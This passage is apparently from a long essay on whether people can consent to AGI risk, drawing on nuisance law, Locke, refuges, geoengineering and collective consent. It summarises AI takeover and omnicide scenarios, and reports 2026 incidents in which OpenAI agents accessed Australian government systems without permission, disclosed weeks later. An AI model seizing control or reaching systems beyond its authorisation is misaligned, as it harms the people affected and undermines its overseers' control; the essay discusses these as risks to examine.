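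By this standard, many people who live near a plant stay there voluntarily, including anyone who wants to spend her life on the street where she was born. The survey Ransom described suggests that people who want to stay where they are far outnumber those who are stuck, at least in the general population.

It doesn't follow that she agrees to the plant. Suppose the man in the locked room notices that a heater is leaking carbon monoxide. He may still prefer staying with his friend to leaving alone, but that doesn't give the landlord permission to leave the heater unrepaired. He puts up with the gas to be with his friend, just as many people put up with a nearby plant to be close to their parents.

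John Rawls was more sceptical about governments. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he wrote that society and culture shape people so early, and tie them so strongly, that a right to emigrate doesn't make their acceptance of a government's authority free. He contrasted this with a church, whose authority people do accept freely where they have liberty of conscience. Living near a plant probably falls between the two. A couple who arrived last year can leave with few regrets, but for older residents of Diamond, leaving meant losing the community they had grown up in.

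Defenders of tacit consent can take a more modest position. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, interprets Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which can be mistaken. On this reading, a company could presume that an informed and silent neighbour had no objection to its plant until she said otherwise. Margie Richard spent more than a decade campaigning for Shell to move her neighbours out of Diamond, so Shell could not have kept presuming that she consented.

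### Coming to the nuisance

Courts have had to decide whether someone who moves next to an existing nuisance loses the right to complain about it. In English and American law, a private nuisance is an unreasonable interference with someone's use of their land, such as constant noise or smoke. Lawyers call the defendant's argument "coming to the nuisance".

*Sturges v Bridgman* (1879) concerned a London confectioner who pounded ingredients in two large mortars in his kitchen. The noise had gone on for more than 30 years according to Quimbee's *Sturges v. Bridgman*, or more than 60 according to isurv's *Sturges v Bridgman*. The kitchen backed onto the garden of a house that a doctor later bought, and the noise did little harm there. In 1873, the doctor built a consulting room in the garden, against the kitchen wall, and sued.

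The confectioner argued that he had acquired a right to make the noise by making it for over 20 years without complaint. The Court of Appeal disagreed and ordered him to stop. As e-lawresources' *Sturges v Bridgman [1879] 11 Ch D 852 Court of Appeal* explains, nobody could have sued over the noise before the consulting room existed, so those years didn't count. Lord Justice Thesiger reasoned that a right acquired through long use depends on the neighbour's acquiescence, and that we can't presume people consent to something they have no power to prevent.

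This is close to Simmons's view that silence counts as consent only if the person could have objected. It also applies directly to plants, because most neighbours have no power to stop an operator who holds a valid licence. Thesiger also had a practical reason. If the confectioner had won, anyone who started a noisy business beside empty land could have limited the land's use for ever without paying its owner.

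Lawyers often cite *Sturges* for the rule that coming to the nuisance is no defence. London Law Map (2014) notes that the UK Supreme Court cast doubt on this reading in *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014). In that case, two people had bought a house near a speedway stadium about 30 years after racing began there. The court ruled for them because they used the house as a home, as earlier owners had. But Lord Neuberger suggested that someone who builds on their land, or changes how they use it, after a nearby activity has begun may sometimes have to put up with that activity.

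He limited the suggestion to nuisances that affect the senses, such as noise and smells, and to businesses that operate reasonably. It therefore wouldn't help a company whose badly maintained tank might blow up the new houses.

Newcomers can also lose out because courts consider what is normal for the area. Thesiger remarked that a nuisance in Belgrave Square, one of London's grandest addresses, wouldn't necessarily be one in Bermondsey, then full of tanneries. The Law Gazette reports that Lord Leggatt defended him against the charge of snobbery, explaining that Thesiger wasn't giving richer districts greater protection. But the effect can be similar, because people who can afford only a home among factories have to tolerate more noise and smell than people in a quiet square, whether or not they agreed to it.

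The main question in the best-known American case, *Spur Industries v Del E. Webb* (1972), was who should pay. A cattle feedlot had operated in farmland about 15 miles west of Phoenix, Arizona, since 1956. A few years later, the developer Del Webb bought 20,000 acres nearby, for much less than land near the city cost, and began to build a retirement town, Sun City. The feedlot also expanded. By 1967, it held 20,000 to 30,000 cattle, and the town had come close enough for residents to suffer from the flies and the smell. Webb sued, claiming that more than 1,300 lots were unfit to sell for housing.

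The Arizona Supreme Court ordered Spur to stop operating the feedlot there, but it also ordered Webb to pay Spur's reasonable costs of moving or closing. Webb had knowingly brought thousands of people near the feedlot and profited from the cheap land. If Webb had been the only one affected, the court would have rejected its claim because Webb had come to the nuisance. But the court also had to consider the residents' health and comfort.

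The residents had also come to the nuisance, since the feedlot was there before their houses. The court protected them anyway, without asking whether each buyer had noticed the smell before signing. It used the order of arrival to decide who should bear the cost, but did not treat living in Sun City as permission for the feedlot to continue.

Legislatures can take away a newcomer's right to sue over an existing hazard. Every American state has a right-to-farm law, and many of these laws prevent newcomers from suing farms that were there first. A family that moves next to a pig farm may therefore have no case, even if it knew nothing about the farm. Legislatures would not need to remove this right if everyone gave it up by moving there.

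Courts have made a similar distinction in employment cases. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a man was drilling rock while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew this was dangerous but kept working, and a stone fell and injured him. The House of Lords held that he hadn't accepted the risk merely by staying in the job. He could have resigned at any time, whereas many people living near a plant would find it harder to move away.

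### Whether a real exit would be enough

Suppose a company does everything it can to make staying near its plant a free choice. It writes to every household within half a mile, explains that the plant exposes them to a 10-in-a-million chance of a dangerous dose each year, and offers to buy their homes for what they would be worth if the plant weren't there. It pays for the move and helps people find somewhere similar to live. The offer stays open for a year, and the company says in the letter that anyone who stays after that accepts the risk.

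This comes much closer to consent than anything Shell offered in Norco. Shell denied that its offer had anything to do with health, so a resident who took its loan and stayed could hardly have known that she was accepting a health risk.

The imaginary letter satisfies Simmons's conditions for most adults, but it still has a problem. Suppose a man wants to practise archery across his neighbour's garden. He offers to buy her house at a generous price, pay for her move, and give her a year to decide, and he says he will take her staying as agreement to the arrows. She stays and says nothing. Few people would think he may now start shooting, because he had no right to make her choose between leaving and agreeing.

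In Puryear's example, the port authorities control the terminal, so they may set the terms on which people enter it. He also imagines a host who announces that guests who stay past ten agree to help pay for the cleaning. The host may set that condition because it is the host's house, but a chemical company can't do the same to its neighbors because it doesn't own the surrounding streets. The philosopher Michael Huemer raised the same difficulty for governments in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). Residence can't give a government authority over a territory if the government needs that authority before it can tell people to agree or leave.

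The company could reply that its licence entitles it to set these terms. That may be true, but then its right to impose the risk comes from the public body that granted the licence. The residents' decision to stay adds little to that right, though it may show that they weren't desperate to leave.

The argument that staying counts as consent works better against people who arrive later. Someone who buys a house beside a working plant can't complain that the company forced her to choose between her home and her safety, because it wasn't her home yet. She may have accepted the risk she knew about, but not whatever the company later does there. Families who settled beside the Bhopal plant when it only packaged pesticides, for example, hadn't agreed to what it made later.

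A resident can also stay and object openly. Huemer argues that a clear statement of dissent overrides any agreement that others might infer from a person's behaviour. If a customer tells a waiter that he won't pay for a meal and the waiter brings it anyway, the restaurant can't claim that he agreed to pay by ordering. A resident who writes to the company every year to object, but stays because her mother lives next door, is in a similar position. If the company carries on regardless of her letters, it isn't relying on her consent.

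A real exit is therefore not enough to make staying count as consent, but it may still be necessary. In Locke's locked room, a man who loves the company and a man who hates it both remain, so an observer can't tell from their presence what either has agreed to. If the door opens and one of them walks out, we can begin to infer something from the other's decision to stay. While the door is locked, the man who is happy to be there can still agree to stay by saying so, as the Antarctic technician agreed to the winter before the last flight left.

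## Why moving does not reduce exposure to an AGI catastrophe

Step 3 of the argument from the plant to AGI is that nobody can move away from the risk from AGI. If that is right, a person's chance of surviving a catastrophe is the same wherever they live. But some wealthy people have bought bunkers or land on remote islands, presumably because they think location would matter in at least some disasters.

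### How much of the risk depends on place

We can split the individual risk at a location into two parts:

$$R(x) = G + L(x)$$

A person faces a risk $G$ wherever she lives, plus an extra risk $L(x)$ from living at location $x$. Moving changes only $L(x)$, so even the best move leaves her with $G$.

$G$ is practically zero for accidents at a chemical plant because the gas and heat don't reach the next county, so moving between the British risk contours could cut a household's risk by 97%.

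For AGI, suppose that a person's chance of dying in a catastrophe is 5%, and that a tenth of this depends on where she lives. $L(x)$ is then 0.5 percentage points, and in the safest place on Earth she would still face a 4.5% chance. Both numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the second:

| Share of the 5% risk that depends on place | Risk after the best possible move |
|---|---|
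| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 97% | 0.15% |

Cutting the risk by a tenth is a small relative change, but it removes 5,000 chances in a million, about 17 times as many as moving away from the British plant. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth $50,000 to one person, so someone who believed these numbers might sensibly pay to move.

She still wouldn't have exited, because most of the risk would remain. Her remaining 4.5% risk would be 150 times the chance of a dangerous dose that the plant's neighbour would have faced by staying for 30 years.

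Extinction kills everyone, so a person's chance of dying in it is the same wherever they live. Step 3 is therefore true of extinction by definition. Location could still matter in a disaster that leaves survivors, and the definition does not establish how likely extinction is compared with such a disaster.

### Why the harm might not weaken with distance

Unlike a chlorine leak, the main harms that AGI might cause wouldn't become weaker as they spread.

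People can copy software and run it anywhere that has suitable computers. The most capable AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, but many countries have data centres that contain them. How far someone lives from a data centre has almost no effect on what the software there could do to them. A model running in Memphis can send a command to a water pump in Perth about as easily as to one across the street. A war over AI might be an exception, because an enemy could bomb the data centre and kill people living nearby.

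People who have never used AI also depend on computer networks, finance and supply chains. A farmer in Malawi without a phone may still rely on imported fertiliser, a lorry that runs on imported diesel, and a bank that pays for both. If those systems failed, she could lose her harvest whether or not she used AI. A village that grows its own food and buys nothing from outside would be affected much later, if at all.

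An engineered pathogen would not thin out with distance as chlorine does, because a virus makes more copies of itself in each person it infects. The hundredth town it reaches can suffer as badly as the first. Isolation can still protect people. In 1918, a ship brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. Neighbouring American Samoa strictly quarantined ships and recorded no influenza deaths. But quarantine would not have worked if someone had released the virus on both sets of islands on the same day.

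Damage to the atmosphere can also spread around the world. After the Tambora volcano erupted in Indonesia in 1815, the weather cooled so much that crops failed the next year in New England and western Europe. Soot from a large nuclear war could cause similar crop failures on a larger scale. Some regions would probably suffer less than others, so where people live would still matter somewhat.

Humans could permanently lose control to AI systems without any physical harm spreading. People fleeing a dictatorship need a country the dictator doesn't rule. If AI systems controlled governments, armies and banks everywhere, no such country would exist. If only one country had lost control, its citizens might still be able to leave, but that would help only until the systems took over the next country too.

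### Whether location would matter in five scenarios

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. It classifies them by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system. It illustrates each with a short story, and we can ask whether a person in that story could have survived by living elsewhere.

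In one scenario, a war starts between states that have handed the defence of their borders to millions of drones with fixed rules about when to attack. One violation triggers an automatic response, which triggers another, until the war is global and kills almost everyone. Location would matter a good deal, at least at first. A sheep farmer in the Falkland Islands would probably outlive someone beside a contested border. She might survive the war if neither side had a reason to attack the islands and she could feed herself without imports.

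In one scenario, an economy that no longer depends on people causes mass death that nobody intended. Robots become the world's main producers and consumers, and in more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Some regions also become polluted with substances that are toxic to people but harmless to machines. Most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects within a few years of the world giving up farming.

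A family could gain some time by moving to a country that still had farms, then moving again when that country gave up its farms. But good farmland is hard to hide, and the robots' owners would have the same reason to take it over in every country.

In one scenario, robotics companies and governments are at war, and one company releases a lethal pathogen everywhere. It has a vaccine for its employees, and it also hopes to use the vaccine in negotiations. The negotiations fail, and most humans die within months. If the vaccine worked, a receptionist at the company's headquarters could be safer than a hermit in the mountains. Her job would give her protection that she couldn't have gotten by moving.

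A small group that wants everyone dead could use simulated worlds to rehearse a coordinated attack on humanity, then carry it out. A remote home offers much less protection from such a group than from a danger that spreads by chance, such as an infection carried by travellers, because the group has a reason to search remote places too.

In one AI takeover scenario, an AI system acquires a copy of a more capable one, and together they take control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A global war follows between people who accept the systems' rule and people who reject it. The survivors live comfortably until the systems have built an economy that can run without people. The systems then use living things, including people, as fuel and building materials. Living far from the fighting could help someone survive the war, but not the final stage.

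Critch and Tsimerman set out to describe disasters that kill all or almost all humans, so they had no reason to include one that spared South America. Their stories therefore can't show that location rarely matters. Critch and Tsimerman also don't estimate how likely any of the stories is.

Even so, four of the five stories allow for survivors. If one person in a thousand survived, there would be 8.3 million survivors, probably concentrated in certain places. Location could therefore account for a substantial share of a person's risk, especially in the war between states.

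Moving reduces a person's risk only if she can tell beforehand which places will be safer. British hill farmers could not have known this before the Chernobyl accident. Someone choosing a refuge from AGI today would have to guess whether the main danger will be a war, a pathogen or a loss of farmland, and the best place to live may differ for each.

### AI agents that reached Australian government systems

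Nothing like these stories has happened, but in 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) reached organisations thousands of miles from the company that developed them.

In June, an agent from the American company OpenAI hacked the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* reports that OpenAI later disclosed that an agent had also accessed a New South Wales parks service web application without permission. It also says that OpenAI's agents accessed Australia's national health statistics agency and two state bodies.

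The Medicare incident affected Australians, although OpenAI is based in San Francisco, about 12,000 kilometres from Sydney. They could not have been using the model involved, which was for internal use only.

The incidents are evidence that agents can reach across borders, but not that they could cause a catastrophe. Authorities said the agent in the Medicare portal had not accessed patients' medical records. Australia's deputy prime minister described some of the other contacts as "entirely normal". Human hackers have also broken into foreign computers for decades without threatening humanity's survival.

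Anyone who plans to leave for a refuge when a catastrophe begins would need a much faster warning than the Australian government received about the Medicare incident. Cybernews reports that the incident took place on 18 June, that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, and that the company told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages that show further delays and worries in Canberra.

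### Islands and bunkers

Islands that can feed themselves are probably among the best refuges. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 20 island nations in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020) and ranked Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. An island's government can keep out a virus by stopping ships and planes, if it acts before the virus arrives. But stopping ships and planes doesn't keep out software, and OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government systems.

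Bunkers work best against dangers that fade. Two weeks after a nuclear explosion, radiation from its fallout is about a thousandth of what it was one hour after the blast. A pathogen may also die out when there are no new people for it to infect. Occupants with enough food may survive by waiting in the bunker until it is safe to come out.

The danger from an AI takeover might not fade with time. Suppose a couple enters a bunker with five years of food. If machines still control the land above when the food runs out, the couple faces the same danger as before. The five years may matter a great deal to them, but they haven't exited, because their chance of eventually dying in the catastrophe is about the same. If the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control that kills nobody, the bunker doesn't help, since the people inside have no more control over the world than the people outside.

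Most bunker owners live away from their bunkers. An executive who works in San Francisco and owns a shelter in Kansas has to recognise the danger, leave in time and get there. In Critch and Tsimerman's pathogen story, he might be infected before he leaves and carry the disease into the shelter.

Few people could afford such a place. Evan Osnos's *Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich* (2017) describes a converted missile silo in Kansas with room for about 75 people and supplies for five years. An apartment that filled a whole floor cost $3 million, more than 30 years' income for the median American household. A family could store food in a cellar for far less, but the food would run out sooner and the cellar would offer less protection from anyone who came looking.

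Refuges have limited space, so not everyone can get out, as in Cohen's locked room. Sheltering the whole world would take about 110 million bunkers of that size. If 1% of the world's people moved to New Zealand, they would outnumber its current residents by about 16 to one, and the country couldn't feed them for long.

A refuge could still help humanity survive. If 75 people lived through a catastrophe and eventually rebuilt a population, humanity would avoid extinction even though everyone else had died. In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead doubted that building more refuges would do much even to prevent extinction, partly because submarines, existing bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection.

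Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that Elon Musk had told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that people should colonise Mars partly to have somewhere to go if AI turned against them. Hassabis replied that AI would follow them there. A colony that relied on computers and supplies from Earth would have little protection from such an AI.

### Local harms from AI data centres

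Moving does protect people from some of AI's other harms. Musk's AI company, xAI, has a data centre called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Most of the gas turbines that power it are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

In July 2026, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reported that xAI had installed 59 turbines for the project without federal clean air permits. Reuters calculated that each year 30 of them could emit nearly 2,500 short tons of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, and 22 short tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The number of unpermitted turbines peaked at 69, according to *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026).

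xAI and Mississippi's regulators argued that temporary turbines didn't need permits. On 30 October, a federal judge rejected the company's attempt to have a civil rights group's lawsuit dismissed, as Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) explains.

Reuters notes that researchers often treat people within five miles of a site like this as likely to be exposed to its air pollution. But nitrogen oxides help form ozone, which can affect a much wider area, so moving a short distance might offer less protection from ozone.

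Noise also falls with distance, by about six decibels outdoors each time the distance from a single source doubles. Moving from half a mile away to four miles away would therefore reduce it by about 18 decibels, making it less than a third as loud to most people. A move of a few hundred yards might not be enough. In December, Fearn reported in *Amazon, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI face lawsuits over data centre noise issues* that two people suing the company said they couldn't sleep through the night, although they lived more than a mile from the site.

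Southaven's mayor advised unhappy residents to "consider selling", according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* (2026). Moving would reduce their exposure, but it could also require large sacrifices. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that Krystal Polk, who has asthma, gave up her plan to retire in a house across the street from the turbines. She emptied the house, which had been in her family for generations. Another resident, whose friends had suggested that he sell, worried about neighbours who couldn't afford to move, according to Mississippi Today.

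The company, now part of Musk's SpaceX, has since offered to buy homes nearby. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Spacexai Reportedly Offers To Buy 418 Mississippi Homes* (2026) cites an estate agent who said that the company was seeking 418 homes and that 18 owners had agreed to sell. Sellers must give up any claim to damages from a lawsuit over the noise. The mayor called the offers "totally voluntary", but Danielle Dillard, a tenant, had 60 days to leave after her landlord accepted one. The mayor also suggested that company employees could live in the houses, in which case the buyout might not reduce the number of people exposed.

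People on the Tennessee side of the state line can't vote in Mississippi, so they have no say in its permit decisions. Reuters found that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the turbines are Black, compared with 52% across their county. They can get away from the pollution by moving, if they can afford to.

It may also become harder to avoid living near a data centre. Fearn reports that the Pew Research Center estimates 42% of American adults live within five miles of an existing or planned one. Many of these sites will be much quieter and cleaner than the one in Southaven, since few have such a large power plant.

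A family that moves from Southaven to a town 20 miles away will escape the noise and most of the pollution from the turbines that power the computers behind xAI's models. But if one of those models caused a catastrophe, the family would probably be no safer in its new home.

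## Whether the lack of exit alone makes AGI risk nonconsensual

If nobody can move away from AGI risk, staying is no evidence that people accept it, just as staying in Locke's locked room is no evidence that either of the two men wants to be there.

Staying near a plant can be weak evidence of someone's attitude. Suppose that 90% of the people who accept a plant's risk stay beside it, and 60% of those who object stay too. Bayes' rule shows how much we learn when we see that a person has stayed:

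$$\frac{P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{stays})}{P(\text{objects} \mid \text{stays})} = \frac{P(\text{stays} \mid \text{accepts})}{P(\text{stays} \mid \text{objects})} \times \frac{P(\text{accepts})}{P(\text{objects})}$$

The first ratio on the right is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. If half of the residents accepted the risk to begin with, the odds that someone who stayed accepts it are 3 to 2. With AGI, everyone stays whatever they think, so the ratio is 1 and staying is no evidence of whether someone accepts the risk.

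But this also means the lack of an exit is no evidence that people object. Someone who already believed that most people welcome AGI can go on believing it. Step 4 of the argument, that nobody has accepted the risk, needs other support.

### The missing premise

Step 4 follows from step 3 only if people haven't consented to the risk in any other way. The engineers who knowingly take the risk have consented, so the argument can show at most that nearly everyone else hasn't.

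Two cases show why the extra premise is needed. In the first, a cargo ship is already at sea when the captain proposes a shortcut through pack ice. She explains that it would save ten days but has a 1-in-50 chance of sinking the ship, and says she will take the longer route if anyone objects. All 20 crew members vote for the shortcut, so they have all consented to the risk even though none of them can leave the ship.

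The sailors had an earlier exit, since they could have turned down the job, but their consent to the short cut does not seem to depend on it. Suppose the ship has also picked up five castaways from a lifeboat, who never chose to join the voyage. If they hear the same explanation and also vote for the short cut, their consent seems just as good as the crew's.

In the other case, a retired judge lives beside a chemical plant but owns two other houses far away. She stays for her garden and writes to the operator every January to object. She hasn't consented to the risk, even though she could easily leave at any time.

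The table below adds two people from earlier sections, so that it covers every combination.

| | Has consented | Has not consented |
|---|---|---|
| **Can leave** | A buyer who reads the safety report and agrees to the risk | The judge who objects every January |
| **Cannot leave** | The crew that votes for the short cut | Hume's man, carried aboard a ship while asleep |

Everyone is in the bottom row with respect to AGI, but that doesn't tell us which column they belong in.

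### Exit and refusal

The crew could consent because each of them could have stopped the captain from taking the short cut. Similarly, a patient can't leave halfway through an appendectomy or get her appendix back afterwards, but she can consent because she can refuse beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that the requirement of informed consent gives a single person with no medical training a veto over some treatments, even if many doctors disagree with her.

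An escape route wouldn't replace that veto. If a surgeon operated on her without asking, the fact that the operation was reversible wouldn't excuse him. Similarly, suppose someone built a perfectly safe colony on the Moon and offered everyone a free place there. People could get away from AGI, but the AI companies would have no more right than the archer to make them choose between leaving and agreeing to the risk.

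The main obstacle to consent is therefore that most people can't refuse AGI, not that they can't escape it. Exit still matters a great deal to people who can't refuse a risk, because leaving is their only other way to avoid it.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Olle Häggström, 2025) gives an example in which people can refuse a risk. A passenger is in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the passenger says no.

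Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release its GPT-5 model. He mentions three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, far more is at stake, and the driver asked his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people he might endanger. Häggström thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

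That is doubtful for the unknown probability, which could turn out to be far below 1%, and Häggström himself says he wouldn't object to a small enough risk. But he is right that asking matters. If the driver had jumped the gap without asking and landed safely, he still wouldn't have had permission. Likewise, the fact that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 doesn't show that people had agreed to the release.

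### Why a veto for everyone is unworkable

A driver can ask three passengers, but a company that wanted everyone's consent to AGI would have to ask about 8.3 billion people. If each of $N$ people independently has a probability $q$ of objecting, the probability that nobody objects is

$$(1-q)^N$$

Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the probability of unanimous agreement would be about 1 in 4,000. Giving everyone a veto would in practice ban AGI and almost anything else that affects the whole world.

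The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent is the wrong standard for engineering projects and other decisions that affect whole groups, partly because giving every affected person a veto isn't realistic. Häggström reports Hansson's view that a weaker requirement shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Hansson also argued that the affected group is often too hard to identify. A company that plans a new road can't list everyone who will breathe the exhaust. This is less of a problem for AGI, because the group that a catastrophe could affect is everyone alive.

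His most important objection was that under informed consent, people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should be able to help develop the alternatives. Asking people "AGI, yes or no?" would leave out options that many of them might prefer, such as building it 20 years later or building only systems that each do one job. Someone who would vote for AGI over no AI at all might prefer a system that can only design drugs.

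Hansson thought informed consent might still apply to a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. An AI company can ask each of its engineers whether they accept the risk, and an engineer who says no can work elsewhere. But leaving wouldn't stop the project, and the engineer would still be exposed to the risk.

Hansson's argument gives us a reason to doubt that every risky project needs everyone's consent, but it doesn't show that anyone has consented.

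### Wong on consent to geoengineering

Solar geoengineering raises many of the same problems. The best-known proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. Nobody could move to a different climate system, so critics have argued that people can't consent to geoengineering.

Pak-Hang Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) examined whether explicit, implied or hypothetical consent could make a decision about geoengineering legitimate. Wong found serious problems with all three, but he also thought many critics had considered only explicit consent.

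**Explicit consent** is what earlier sections call express consent. Asking everyone would be difficult in practice, and Wong points out that geoengineering would also affect people who haven't been born and can't be asked. Even those who can be asked might not be able to give valid consent, because scientists don't know all the effects and it is hard to ensure that a choice is voluntary when nobody can opt out. All of these problems apply to AGI. The crew's vote suggests that the last problem is manageable if people can refuse, but the captain could also tell the crew the odds, and nobody knows the odds for AGI.

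Implied consent relies on people's decisions about similar risks. Wong objects that this requires an objective way to compare risks, and that values from one part of life may not carry over to another. Implied consent also lets experts decide for everyone else, since they can claim to know what people have already accepted instead of asking them.

Such comparisons can be misleading, as motorcycling shows. About 700 American motorcyclists die each year for every million registered motorcycles, so someone who rides for 40 years has very roughly a 2.8% chance of dying that way. This is close to some estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. But a motorcyclist chooses to ride, can stop whenever he likes, and expects his children to survive if he crashes, so his riding is almost no evidence of whether he would accept a similar risk of everyone dying.

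**Hypothetical consent** is easier to claim because nobody has to be asked. Wong mainly worries about where its authority comes from. If a policy is justified because it is fair, saying that reasonable people would have agreed to it adds little. People also disagree about what makes a good life, so they might not accept the same imaginary conditions for deciding.

They might not even agree if they shared the same facts and wanted only to live longer. Suppose AGI has a probability $p$ of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise gives each person $b$ extra years of life. Someone who expects to live another $r$ years gains from it on average if

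$$(1-p)(r+b) > r$$

With a 10% risk and five extra years, a woman who expects to live another 10 years would get an average of 13.5 years, so she would accept. Her granddaughter, who expects another 60, would get an average of 58.5, so she would decline. If both are reasoning well, there is no single answer to what people would agree to.

### Whether critics of geoengineering leap to their conclusion

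Some critics call sulphate injection undemocratic because people couldn't opt out of it or directly decide how it was used. Wong calls it "an unwarranted leap" to conclude from this that people can't consent to it. There are other kinds of consent, and insisting on explicit consent assumes a view of democracy in which a decision is legitimate only if the people affected took part in making it. Someone who prefers representative democracy may think it enough that people would accept the institutions that decide.

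The same criticism applies to the argument about AGI. People may be able to consent to a risk even if they can't leave or can't decide individually. For instance, a nation could vote to accept the risk, or people could choose representatives to decide about it.

But Wong's reply does little to help a defender of AGI, because a company that relies on hypothetical consent hasn't received anyone's agreement. Wong also focuses on whether a decision is legitimate and sets aside how to justify the risk to each person who bears it. A legitimate parliament could approve sulphate injection without the consent of a farmer who expects to lose her monsoon rains.

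Wong describes two ways to choose between kinds of consent. One starts with a theory of a good political system and works out which kind of consent that system requires. The other starts with the situation, including what is practical and what the people affected believe about politics. He suggests that because sulphate injection would affect so many people, the second approach might favour something other than explicit consent.

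However, practical limits are a poor reason to lower the standard for consent. A surgeon who has trouble reaching a patient by phone can't assume she agrees just because she once had a similar operation. If her life is in danger, he may be allowed to operate without her consent, but he should then give the emergency as his reason.

### Whether a society can consent

Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would stop technological progress, but he still thinks AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent", partly because even a successful AGI would transform jobs and much of the rest of society. He says this consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition was met.

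Häggström's "collective consent" is closer to collective authorisation, since it would bind people who voted against it. Suppose the ship's crew votes 19 to 1 for the short cut and the captain takes it. The sailor who voted no would have a weaker complaint if the whole crew had agreed beforehand to follow the majority, but most people never agreed to follow a world majority on AGI.

Others doubt that the idea of a society consenting makes sense. Two writers argued about this in June 2025 in the comments under Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, wrote that a substantial risk of violent disempowerment could be acceptable if people broadly consented to it in return for the benefits of AI, but he doubted that they had.

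Matthew Barnett, who wrote the original essay and co-founded a company that aims to automate work, replied that consent makes sense for individuals in specific circumstances but much less for whole societies. He argued that nobody asked society to consent to agriculture or the industrial revolution, and that collective consent to such changes is neither meaningful nor achievable. He would instead weigh the costs and benefits of AI development, and he thinks the benefits are greater.

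Barnett's examples show that societies have often changed without consent, but not that consent was impossible in every case. Agriculture developed over thousands of years, and there was never a moment when someone could have put it to a vote. A few companies are trying to build AGI, however, and a government could ask its citizens whether to let them continue.

James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* mentions movements that treat data as a collective resource, which others may use only with the group's consent. His examples include First Nations organisations in Canada and Māori organisations in New Zealand, according to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*. These examples show that collective consent can be meaningful where a group has recognised ways to decide, but humanity as a whole has no comparable institution.

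Greenblatt then proposed a hypothetical test in which 100 randomly chosen English speakers would spend several months talking to experts and reading about AI, then decide how much risk of disempowerment to accept in exchange for faster progress. He asked whether Barnett would change his mind if they strongly disagreed with him.

Barnett doubted that he would. He thought people reason differently about large policy questions than about their own lives, so the panel's conclusion wouldn't reveal what they really wanted. He also thought a few months was too short, and compared the idea to letting people who had read about vaccines online design vaccine policy. He guessed that the panel would let AI development continue at about its current speed, or slightly slower, with more regulation.

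The vaccine comparison is weaker than it looks. A patient knows far less about surgery than her doctor, but she still decides whether to have an operation. The journalist Sigal Samuel makes a related point in Vox, quoting Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, who thinks voters shouldn't have to work out the details of AI policy but are the right people to say which direction society should take.

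Ireland tried something like Greenblatt's panel. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends studying the country's abortion laws, and 64% of those who voted recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. In 2018, 66.4% of voters in a referendum on a related question supported removing the constitutional ban. A small panel can come close to the public's view, though Irish people had argued about abortion for decades and far fewer people have thought about AGI. The referendum also gave the decision an authority that the panel alone didn't have.

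### Whether using AI counts as consent

Using AI products might also count as a form of agreement. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and some people say this shows that the public consents to what AI companies are doing.

Samuel's 2024 article gives three replies to the argument that people consent to AGI by using AI products. Many users don't know the costs of AI, such as the energy it consumes. Some feel they have to use it to avoid falling behind at work, much as Samuel stays on the social network X because journalists are expected to be there. And even if using a particular product counts as consent to that product, it doesn't mean users have agreed to the larger project of building AGI.

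The last reply is the strongest. A father who uses a chatbot for his shopping list has agreed only to use a chatbot, even if nobody forces him to and he knows exactly how much electricity it takes. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, notes that consent has a subject, scope and duration, so lending someone a car for an errand doesn't let them use it for every journey. The father's subscription may help pay for AGI research, but that doesn't mean he has agreed to the research, just as we wouldn't say that a commuter has agreed to everything her train fare helps the railway build.

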